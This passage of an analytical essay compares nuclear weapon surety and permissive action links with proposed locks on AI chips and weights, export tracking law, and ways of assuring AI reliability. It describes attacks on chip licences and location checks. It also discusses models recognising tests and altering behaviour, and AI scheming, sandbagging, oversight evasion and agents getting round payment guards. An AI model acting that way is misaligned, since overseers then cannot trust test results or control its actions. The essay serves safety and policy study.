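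Longer licences don't remove the conflict. To keep the chips running through any three-day loss of connection, the owner must always hold at least three days' worth of licences, and thieves who take everything get those three days as well. Keeping spare licences in a safe away from the chips is better, but somebody on site must then have access to the safe. Nuclear planners faced the same problem when they decided how widely to distribute PAL codes.

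The usefulness of a stolen day depends on the thief's goal. A three-month training run would need about 90 daily renewals, so a thief would barely get started in one day, but running a stolen model for a single attack may take only an afternoon.

All of this assumes the lock holds. O'Gara and colleagues describe attacks on the meter, the throttle and the power supply, any of which could let a chip run past its allowance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the hardware security problems of on-chip verification "severe, unsolved". A software update might be able to add licences to today's chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this very unlikely to hold against a state. Security cameras and other devices that reveal tampering might help, if inspectors can get into the building to install them.

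A lock on an AI chip is harder to secure than a PAL. American soldiers guard the nuclear weapons, want the locks to work and would notice a missing bomb. But a smuggled chip is held by the person the lock is meant to stop, who has plenty of time to take it apart and can practise on spares.

Some designs restrict what chips do together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a "fixed set", in which chips will not join networks large enough to train a major model. It also describes programmable devices that would refuse any computation an international agreement forbids. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker might get around a fixed set by compromising only a few chips and using them as bridges between supposedly separate clusters, whereas someone evading a licence has to deal with every chip.

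### Checking where a chip is

Location verification usually works by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in real networks travel more slowly and take indirect routes, so most schemes estimate distance from typical delays and combine the results from several servers. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

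Owners gain little by delaying replies, because regulators can assume the worst about any chip they can't locate. Renting a private fibre line works better, because replies arrive faster than they would over the public internet, and a scheme calibrated on typical delays would place the chip closer to the server than it is. An attacker could also extract the chip's private key and load it onto another chip in a permitted country, which would reply in place of the smuggled one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open whether current chips could resist this attack. Satellite positioning is an alternative, but it needs an antenna on or near the chip, and ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake.

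The check only raises an alarm. To stop a smuggled chip from working, a regulator would have to combine the check with a licence and refuse the next renewal. A false alarm could disable an innocent customer's chips. The check also needs a connection, but some of the most secure data centres are kept offline so that nobody can steal the weights over the internet. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict among the unsolved problems.

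### Locking the weights

Encrypting the weights resembles the encrypted firing times that many people attribute to modern PALs. The developer keeps the model encrypted, so a thief who copies the file gets nothing usable. When a chip needs the model, a key service checks a signed proof that the chip is an approved type running approved software, and then sends the key to a protected part of the chip. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions proposals to protect models in this way with hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys. O'Gara and colleagues add that encrypting the links between chips could protect weights during training.

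The chip must still decrypt the weights to use them, so an attacker who breaks into its protected area can read them there. A customer with valid access can pass every check and still use the model to commit a crime, much as a president with genuine codes can act on a false warning. If a developer loses the key, it can't recover the model. Backup keys solve that problem, but each one gives attackers another key to steal.

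Multi-party approval protects against a disloyal insider. The simplest version requires two employees to agree before anyone copies the weights. A stronger version mathematically splits the key into three shares, so that any two holders can rebuild it but one alone learns nothing about it. If each holder is out of reach 5% of the time, requiring all three to agree blocks legitimate access about 14% of the time. Requiring any two blocks it less than 1% of the time, but then two corrupt holders can rebuild the key without the third.

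An army may go decades without arming a nuclear weapon for actual use, so the procedure can be elaborate. A commercial model may answer millions of requests a day, too many for keyholders to convene and approve each one. Their approval is practical for rare acts, such as exporting the weights or changing the software allowed to use them, but ordinary use needs some other safeguard.

### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

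In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the company blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. He wrote that a switch beyond the user's control is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would exploit. He compared it with the Clipper Chip, a failed American plan from the 1990s for encryption hardware with built-in government access. He considered features for finding a lost phone different because the user controls them. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there.

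Defenders of location checks answer that verifying a chip's location does not require an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, says they protect privacy and would let American companies export more, since officials could approve sales without losing track of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument about countries that are neither allies nor adversaries, although they doubt that governments would relax existing controls without extremely high confidence. Even a licensing system need not include an off switch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an arrangement that would give the verifier "visibility but not veto power".

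These replies answer the objections to location checks, but not the objections to a licence that can stop a chip. If one provider licenses most of the world's AI chips, it creates a common-cause failure in both directions, because a thief with its signing key can license smuggled chips indefinitely and an attacker who takes its servers offline can halt legitimate work everywhere. Several independent providers would make a shutdown less likely, but each would have a key worth stealing. Such a licence also raises the question Lord Kennet raised about Trident, since a foreign customer who needs a code from Washington has given Washington a veto.

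So far Congress has focused on tracking. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which Stephen Nellis of Reuters described as a response to reports of smuggling into China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while the sponsor's press release, *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, reported a vote of 42–0.

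The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting illegal diversion. The department would choose the mechanism, and periodic inspections could be enough. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, makes the good objection that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips, which is why nuclear inspections rely on short notice.

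The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia staff discussed the technical details with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, who said in November that they had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

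In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that Senate leaders planned to attach the bill to the annual defence act. In mid-November it was still under negotiation, and the final text was due in December.

### When the United States shared nuclear locks

The Chip Security Act would not meet Matheny's standard, because a rival has no reason to want a device that helps Washington deny it chips. Rivals would welcome a safety lock only if they controlled it. Moscow could use American ideas about PALs because it would hold its own codes.

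In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States has shared such technology by comparing four cases: the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. He found that simple ideas are easy to share, but sharing complex devices that engineers must integrate into a weapon requires sustained trust between the technical experts on both sides.

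Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s (NSCAI dates the sharing to the 1970s). Both governments saw the benefit. The idea was simple, so American officials could explain an early PAL without revealing how their weapons worked, and anyone who understood the principle could design a version for their own bomb.

By the 1990s American locks were deep inside the weapon, so helping another country build such a lock meant discussing the inside of a warhead. American and Russian weapons scientists built up enough trust to work together on warhead safety and security, but the United States did not share PALs with China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) blames this on a lack of earlier engagement, although other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

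Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States and China began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that the Chinese were "eager to learn". This did not lead to cooperation on locks for warheads.

Pakistan is harder to explain by technical trust alone. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American devices might contain a secret kill switch. Ding's explanation is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the politics because there are only four cases and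 they differ in many ways besides the complexity of the technology.

### Sharing AI locks with China

By Ding's standard, most of the ideas behind AI locks are easy to share. O'Gara and colleagues have published the outline of a licensing system, including its defences against forgery, and splitting a key among several holders is a standard technique in cryptography. A chip that can resist months of tampering in an adversary's laboratory is harder to share, like a modern PAL, because its designers would have to reveal a good deal about it to convince a rival that it contained no trapdoor.

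Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperation between rivals. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. They find that researching verification and writing shared protocols suit rivals better than joint infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. Verification mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, so it need not produce new capabilities. But joint work on hardware could expose chip designs, and a partner might insert a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

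Standards for protecting model weights come closest to what Matheny wanted. Bucknall and colleagues propose that rivals could agree on cryptographic methods and on ways for a third party to check a laboratory's security without seeing its weights. Each country would keep its own keys. Countries already cooperate this way on general encryption standards while keeping their implementations secret. Shared standards would make Chinese models harder for Washington to steal, but also harder for criminals and terrorists to steal.

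RAND is more wary of technical cooperation and thinks the safer subjects may be risk management, incident reporting and agreed danger thresholds. It worries mainly that safety methods often have other uses. Training a model on human ratings can make it more helpful and less harmful, but the same method can teach it Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to get better at them. Research into the inner workings of models has inspired more efficient designs, which are useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips. RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most of this themselves, but thinks a lead of a few months could still matter.

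This worry is weaker for locks than for other safety work, because encrypting a model's weights does not make the model more capable. RAND's other objection, that giving a rival "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage it to drive faster, does apply to locks. Suppose that a lock halves the daily risk of misuse, but its owner feels safer and keeps the system ready for use on three times as many days. The total risk then rises by half. American commanders behaved somewhat like this when they came to value PALs for letting them spread weapons over more sites during a crisis.

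The case for sharing a lock therefore depends mainly on whether it would change the rival's plans. Making weights harder to steal will not lead a Chinese company that already serves millions of customers to expand much, so better protection is probably a net gain. But a general who has kept an unreliable AI system out of a weapon may decide to use it once engineers have made it more obedient. RAND is right to worry about that case, since a system can become safer and still be dangerous enough to start a crisis. As RAND acknowledges, the same concern can apply to non-technical help, because a good procedure for managing risk may also make deployment easier.

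The technical trust that Ding considers necessary for complex devices is uneven. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, but that their governments cooperate much less. Scientists who write papers together can exchange ideas about locks, but they can't authorise each other to inspect the security hardware of an advanced chip.

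RAND recommends modest contact now so that deeper cooperation is possible later. Official contact can easily lapse, as it has on nuclear security. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). Experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026 to continue the discussion without their governments.

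## Surety: showing that a rare failure will not happen

Coded locks do little to prevent accidents, so the US nuclear programme treats them as only one part of surety, its word for the combined safety, security and control of weapons. Sandia National Laboratories engineers the electronic and mechanical parts of American warheads. Its brochure *What is Surety* defines the term more broadly, as a level of confidence that a system will operate exactly as planned in both expected and unexpected circumstances.

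Confidence that a failure is very unlikely needs reasons, and these are hard to find when the failure has never happened. No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, yet the engineers responsible for these weapons claim to know that the chance of a nuclear explosion in a crash is below one in a million. Similarly, people ask AI developers to show that a model will almost never do something catastrophic that it has not done so far.

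### The Pentagon's four standards

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) is the Pentagon's current instruction. It keeps three standards from the 2013 directive, which require measures to prevent inadvertent arming or launch, deliberate arming or launch without proper authority, and a nuclear yield from weapons that are jettisoned or involved in accidents. The fourth standard, which previously required "adequate security", was reworded to require measures to prevent unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon. The Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, attributes the change to the growing use of digital technology in nuclear systems and quotes an official who said that the standards had not changed in substance since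 1960. The new wording may not bind anyone yet, because changes to the standards take effect only after the Pentagon and the armed services revise their more detailed rules. The main manual (Department of Defense, 2014) still has the old wording, and as of July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, showed no revision of it since 2021.

The instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that the event will not occur. It also counts any "degradation of weapon effectiveness" as a failure of surety, so an engineer cannot meet the standards by building a weapon that never works.

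### The numbers set in 1968

Officials argued for years about how unlikely an accidental explosion had to be. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion and 1 in 125 per year for an atomic bomb. By the late 1960s, some agencies were calculating the chance of an explosion given that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

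Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, settled the matter in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 March 1968. He added a criterion for one-point safety in April. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel, reproduces both texts.

| Event | Highest permitted probability | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Premature nuclear detonation in normal storage and operation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Weapon lifetime |
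| Premature nuclear detonation in an abnormal environment | 1 in 1,000,000 | Accident or exposure |
| Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT after the explosive goes off at one point | 1 in 1,000,000 | One-point detonation |

An implosion weapon has to compress its core evenly, so the surrounding explosive must go off in many places almost at once. One-point safety matters because a crash or fire is more likely to set the explosive off in one place. Walske required the nuclear design itself to make a significant yield unlikely in that case, without relying on a separate safety device. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, keeps all three numbers.

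The figure for accidents assumes that the aircraft has already crashed, so weapon designers cannot count good piloting toward meeting it. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. If each had involved one weapon that just met the criterion, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion across all 32 would have been about 1 in 31,000.

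The two limits on premature detonation apply only before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which prepares it for arming. They also do not cover the scattering of plutonium, for which the 1990 panel found no numerical standard. In 1966 a bomber and a tanker collided over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground. There was no nuclear yield, but the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

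### Goldsboro, 1961

As a simple safeguard, crews kept the core of early nuclear weapons apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight. This method was impossible with a missile and exposed workers to more radiation. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the core already inside, so switches and sensors had to prevent an accidental explosion.

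On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two of these bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell free and broke apart on impact, while the other came down by parachute with little damage. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later reviewed the accident in a memo that Weaver summarises. The aircraft's breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on the parachuted bomb, an example of common-cause failure. The fourth was a switch set to "safe", which Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

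Some bombs of the period had sensors meant to detect the acceleration or air pressure of a real attack, but they could not reliably distinguish a bomb that a crew had dropped from one that had fallen out of a disintegrating aircraft. On many weapons, a small motor turned the ready/safe switch when the motor received 28 volts from the aircraft, but a loose wire could also supply that voltage. Jones noted several cases in which crews had flown with the switch already enabled because of shorted wires or human error.

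### Barriers, strong links and weak links

Around 1968 Sandia set up a group to check whether its designs were safe enough. The engineers burned circuit boards and other parts and found that many of their assumptions were wrong. Boards melted and made new connections, impacts forced switches closed, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group showed the wreckage to visiting officials in what became known as the "burned board room".

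Nobody could list every possible accident, so the engineers looked for a design whose safety did not depend on predicting the exact accident. They called the result Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, and it first entered service on a bomb in 1977.

The design starts with isolation, which means that engineers put the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that keeps out lightning and stray electricity. The space inside the barrier is called the exclusion region.

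A complete barrier would also stop the weapon from working, so the barrier needs gateways, called strong links. These are tough switches that stay in the safe position until they receive a particular pattern of long and short pulses, called a unique signal. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, each weapon typically has two strong links. A person must enter the signal for one, and the weapon does not store it. The other responds when the weapon senses the motion of a proper flight. A steady 28 volts from a broken wire has no effect on either switch, and a wrong pattern makes the switch lock in the safe position.

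A sequence of 24 pulses, each of two possible kinds, can form about 16.8 million patterns, so random electrical noise is very unlikely to produce the right one. The pattern need not be secret, because it only has to guard against accidental signals, such as those caused by lightning. A permissive action link (PAL) is meant to stop a person who knows the pattern.

A strong link can still fail in a hot enough fire. Engineers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails at a much lower temperature, such as a capacitor that stops holding a charge. Ideally it sits beside the strong link, so that the same fire heats both. Wolfgang compares the two to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock. The ice cream melts before the lock softens, just as the weak link disables the weapon before the strong link fails.

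Wolfgang illustrates the numbers with an imaginary warhead that has an ordinary safety switch and two strong links. Each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing:

1. In storage, all three have to fail, so the chance of an unwanted signal getting through is 1 in a billion.
2. In a road accident, a power line falls on the weapon and its ordinary switch no longer works. The two strong links still reduce the chance to 1 in a million.
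3. The vehicle's fuel then catches fire, and nobody can say how well the strong links will hold. The weak link has to have failed already.

As with coded locks, this multiplication is wrong if a single fault can defeat both strong links. A 1 in 100,000 chance of such a fault would raise the risk in the road accident to about 11 in a million, well over the limit. Using different signals for the two strong links removes one possible shared fault, but engineers still have to look for others.

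The "always" demand slowed these safety improvements. In the late 1950s the Army objected to an additional safety switch on missile warheads because it might fail and turn the warhead into a dud. A less sensitive explosive makes plutonium dispersal much less likely in a crash, but it contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so designers left it out of the W88 warhead for Trident missiles. A presidential task group found it "distressing" that officials identified ways to improve stockpile safety in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. As late as 1990 only half the weapons in the stockpile had the new safety system.

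### Sagan's argument and the reply

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion does not show that the system was safe all along. The book uses American nuclear history to test two theories about dangerous organisations.

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that some systems are bound to have a serious accident eventually, even if such accidents are rare. These systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. High-reliability theorists, among them Todd La Porte at Berkeley, were more hopeful. They had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work for years with very few disasters. They credited this record to backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning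 from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

Sagan chose nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory because the US military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. He found many close calls, including false alarms during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also argued that backups could create new dangers, and that military organisations often learned little because officers had reasons to hide or play down their errors.

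A crash in Greenland in January 1968 illustrates his point about backups. The United States kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule so that someone could check whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a breakdown. The bomber, which carried nuclear weapons, crashed several miles from the base. If one of the weapons had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken the explosion for the start of a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the bomber was there to prevent.

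La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed that good organisation could make accidents impossible. They had described what unusually reliable organisations do and how much effort it takes. That fairly answers the charge of complacency, but it doesn't settle whether a nuclear force can keep up the effort for decades. The military also learned something from Thule. It ended its airborne alert flights the next day, and the numerical criteria followed within two months.

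Close calls show that an accident was possible, but not how probable it was. A clean record is not much more informative. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are statistically compatible with a chance of up to about 9% per accident, and many of the early weapons could not have produced a nuclear explosion because their nuclear cores were not inside.

### Why testing cannot supply the number

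The 9% comes from the rule that zero failures in *n* independent trials means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives that limit, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record.

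Three hundred clean trials therefore support a rate below 1 in 100. A rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million clean trials, and 1 in a billion takes 3 billion. If one trial fails, supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about 4.7 million trials. Running millions of trials is not feasible when each one means crashing an aircraft with warheads on board.

Makers of airliners have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously. Their rule of thumb is that someone who has watched a system run for *n* hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance of another *n*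 failure-free hours at about 50%.

Evidence from outside the tests makes a large difference. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers have studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. Most of this assurance comes from the engineers' prior confidence, because even before any tests, the chance that the system will ever fail from a design fault is at most 5%. The tests mainly rule out faults that would have appeared quickly.

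### How nuclear engineers justify one in a million

Nuclear engineers get their prior confidence from physics and from a design that stays the same for decades. They do not need to know how hot a fire will be if they can show that the weak link always fails before the strong link. They can heat both parts in a furnace, compare the results with computer models and check that the order holds for fast and slow fires. Testing safeguards separately also takes far fewer trials. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for one strong link takes about 3,000 clean trials, so two links take about 6,000. Testing them together to support a combined rate of 1 in a million would take about 3 million. To rely on the separate tests, engineers need a physical reason to believe that the two links will not fail together.

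The Department of Energy requires at least two independent safeguards against every credible sequence of events that could lead to an unintended nuclear explosion during work on a weapon. It prefers to remove the hazard. If that is impractical, it wants an engineered safeguard, preferably a passive one, and it relies on procedures only where engineered safeguards won't work. Sandia National Laboratories uses a similar ranking, in which the highest level of surety relies as far as possible on the laws of nature and mathematics. Unlike a safeguard based on a material's known melting point, procedures depend on people being alert and well trained, so the programme also screens its personnel.

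The 1990 panel wanted people with no stake in this reasoning to test it. It proposed "Red Teams" that would look for dangers the designers had missed and could take unresolved disputes as high as the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel wrote that any dispute required proof that the system was safe, not just a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

The one-in-a-million figure rests on an argument that may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that engineers have misunderstood some part of the design, and that if they have, the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per accident. This possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. Weaver, who worked on warhead safety at Sandia, points out that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe.

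Understanding can also fade. The United States stopped designing new warheads in the early 1990s, and its weapons changed little after that. But by the time Sandia began work on the W76-1 in the mid-2000s, many of the people who understood the weapons had left, and Sandia's new engineers had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices.

### Applying the argument to AI

Engineers can trace every route by which electricity might enter an exclusion region, but they can't trace a large AI model's mechanisms in a comparable way, because those mechanisms come from training and nobody designs them one by one. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that understanding such models well enough for strong assurance is currently infeasible. Without that understanding, an AI developer has no counterpart to the 95% confidence that makes limited testing useful.

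Researchers at the American weapons laboratories, most of them at Sandia and some at Los Alamos, have tried to measure this kind of ignorance. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) scores an AI system from 1 to 4 on five subjects: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A high score on performance means that people know how well the system does its job, even if it does it badly.

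The main example was ChatGPT running GPT-4, now an old model, which an analyst might ask about nuclear science. It scored 3 for usability but 2 for performance, because the public tests did not cover the analyst's actual task. It scored 1 for transparency because users could not inspect the weights and its explanations for its answers were made up afterwards. A much narrower program for detecting earthquakes scored 3 for performance, because researchers had tested it on the right kind of data and estimated its uncertainty.

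The transparency score partly reflects what OpenAI kept private, so the company's own engineers could have scored GPT-4 higher. The scale also isn't directly tied to a failure rate, so a system could reach level 4 and still fail once in a hundred uses, as long as everyone knew that rate. But the scale helps buyers see when a developer is offering good test results in place of an understanding of the system.

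AI systems also change often, which makes surety harder to show. A warhead design can stay in service for 30 years, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. Retraining changes the weights, so earlier tests were run on a different model. New tools or instructions can also change what an agent does, even if its weights stay the same. Some old results will probably still apply, but someone has to show which ones.

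A general-purpose model also has a much wider range of inputs than a warhead. A warhead has to be safe under heat, shock, pressure and electricity, and the Pentagon specifies the expected conditions in some detail. The model accepts almost any text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Most are nonsense, and testers can ignore them, but the 3/*n* rule applies only if the tests resemble a random sample of real use, and an attacker looks for unusual inputs that the sample left out.

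### When a model recognises a test

A warhead behaves the same way in a laboratory furnace as in a burning truck at the same temperature, but a model may behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. This does not require intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

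If training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests, a model may have learned to be careful in those situations without intending to deceive anyone. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during safety tests that someone seemed to be testing it. Such remarks make a good result harder to interpret, though they do not prove that the model would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test.

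Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 10% provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so 3 million clean trials count as only 300,000, and a tester who wants to support a failure rate of 1 in a million needs 30 million. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The tester usually doesn't know what percentage of tests the model recognises.

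Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) treats scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a possible failure of reliability. The company, which tests AI models for such behaviour, wants American agencies to set acceptable failure rates in advance. It also wants them to check for sabotage, intentional lying, deliberate underperformance and attempts to escape oversight before deploying a model.

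Setting the acceptable rate first, as Walske did, is a good idea because it prevents an agency from deciding that whatever rate it has observed must be acceptable. It also shows the limits of testing, since an agency that sets a maximum rate of 1 in a million will have to explain how it obtained 3 million realistic trials. Apollo proposes moving gradually from controlled tests to realistic data and from low-stakes to high-stakes settings. This makes the later tests harder to distinguish from real use, but a failure in them can do more damage.

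### Looking inside the model and proving the software around it

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. If they succeeded completely, developers could have something like a nuclear engineer's knowledge of a warhead. Steinmetz and colleagues describe methods that find internal patterns corresponding to particular concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or vulnerable computer code. Researchers can use these patterns to understand a model and to steer its behaviour. They might, for example, suppress a pattern associated with being tested and see whether the model behaves differently.

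Finding a dangerous mechanism is strong evidence that a model has a problem, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it does not, because the same function may be spread over many parts of the model or researchers may not know what to look for. A partial method is still useful as a detector, since catching 90% of dangerous actions in time to stop them would reduce the rate of harm tenfold. Reaching one in a million this way would require several such detectors whose failures are independent, which is hard to establish when they all examine the same model.

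Formal verification can establish a narrower claim with certainty, by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The proof can cover every case the specification allows, including cases no tester would think of. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting AI components inside a larger system with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. Developers can study and verify those guards by established methods, so the safety of the whole system depends less on understanding the AI.

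Suppose an agent can make payments only through a small program that rejects any payment above £1,000 without a manager's digital signature. Engineers can prove that the program never lets a larger unsigned payment through. In this respect the program resembles an exclusion region with a strong link, especially if the signing key is stored where the agent cannot reach it. But the agent could still make a hundred payments of £999, or persuade the manager to sign. In both cases the program would meet its specification, and the fault would be in the specification itself.

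Bloomfield and Rushby think the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering is often writing the requirements, including assumptions about the outside world. This gets harder as the agent's work becomes more varied. It is easy to specify a £1,000 limit on payments but hard to specify which payments would harm the company. A guard that has to judge harm, or recognise a pedestrian, may need an AI model of its own, which brings back the original uncertainty. They suggest using different kinds of guard, restricting each to conditions in which it works well, and using conventional components at the lowest level wherever possible.

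Guards also work against the "always" requirement when they block actions they should allow. If an agent takes a million actions a day and a guard wrongly blocks 1% of them, people have 10,000 mistakes to sort out each day. They will soon want to loosen the guard, much as military commanders resisted switches that might turn a warhead into a dud.

### The advantage of cheap copies

Those who are more hopeful about AI testing have a strong reply to much of this, which is that a developer can copy a model thousands of times and run the copies in simulated situations without destroying anything. Nuclear engineers never had that option, and had to rely on physical reasoning partly because they had so few weapons to destroy in tests.

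The table compares one trial a day with 10,000 copies of a model that each finish a trial in ten minutes.

| Failure rate to support | Clean trials needed | One trial a day | 10,000 copies, ten minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8,200 years | About 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 8.2 million years | Nearly 6 years |

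AI developers can run tests in a weekend that no warhead designer could have run in a lifetime. They can also replay an incident from the same starting point, change one detail and see what happens. And because people use AI models constantly, developers can learn about larger failures from small ones in everyday use. Bloomfield and Rushby cite statistical work showing that finding and fixing faults in operation can make a fleet of aircraft significantly safer over time, even when some repairs are imperfect.

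Because AI models are cheap to copy, developers may be able to get better direct evidence of reliability for bounded tasks with a clear definition of failure than was ever available for warheads. A developer could reasonably claim, for instance, that a model puts a document in the wrong folder less than once in 100,000 attempts. The claim would depend on realistic documents and a reliable way to spot mistakes, but both are feasible.

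The advantage shrinks for long tasks. If each trial takes a full day, 10,000 copies need 300 days to complete 3 million trials, and by then the developer may have released a new version. The advantage also shrinks when failure is hard to recognise, for example when someone has to decide whether a thousand lines of working code contain a deliberate flaw. Copies of a model share its faults. If a million copies misjudge the same rare situation, tests that leave it out won't reveal the fault, and the copies may fail together when it occurs.

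Gradual deployment can help with moderate risks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an aircraft maker with good prior confidence can justify a first year of limited use, then use that year's clean record to support wider use in the next. They warn that resilience, or recovering and learning after a failure, does not directly apply where a single failure would be irreversible. For the existential risks that some people associate with AGI, they suggest the required failure rate might be as low as 1 in a trillion. Showing this by the 3/*n* rule would take 3 trillion clean trials, which even the 10,000 fast copies would need more than 5,000 years to complete.

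The conditional form of Walske's criterion may therefore be more useful for AI than the number it sets. He told designers to assume a crash and limit what could happen next, without asking them how often aircraft crash. An AI developer can likewise assume that a model is misaligned and measure how often its attempts to cause harm get past the safeguards. Apollo Research recommends tests of this kind, which researchers call "control evaluations". If a team instructs a model to attack the safeguards and 3,000 varied attempts all fail, the developer has evidence that attacks like those succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. Because the model has been told to attack, its ability to recognise a test matters less, though it might still hold back its best efforts.

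## The human decision rule in nuclear and military AI policy

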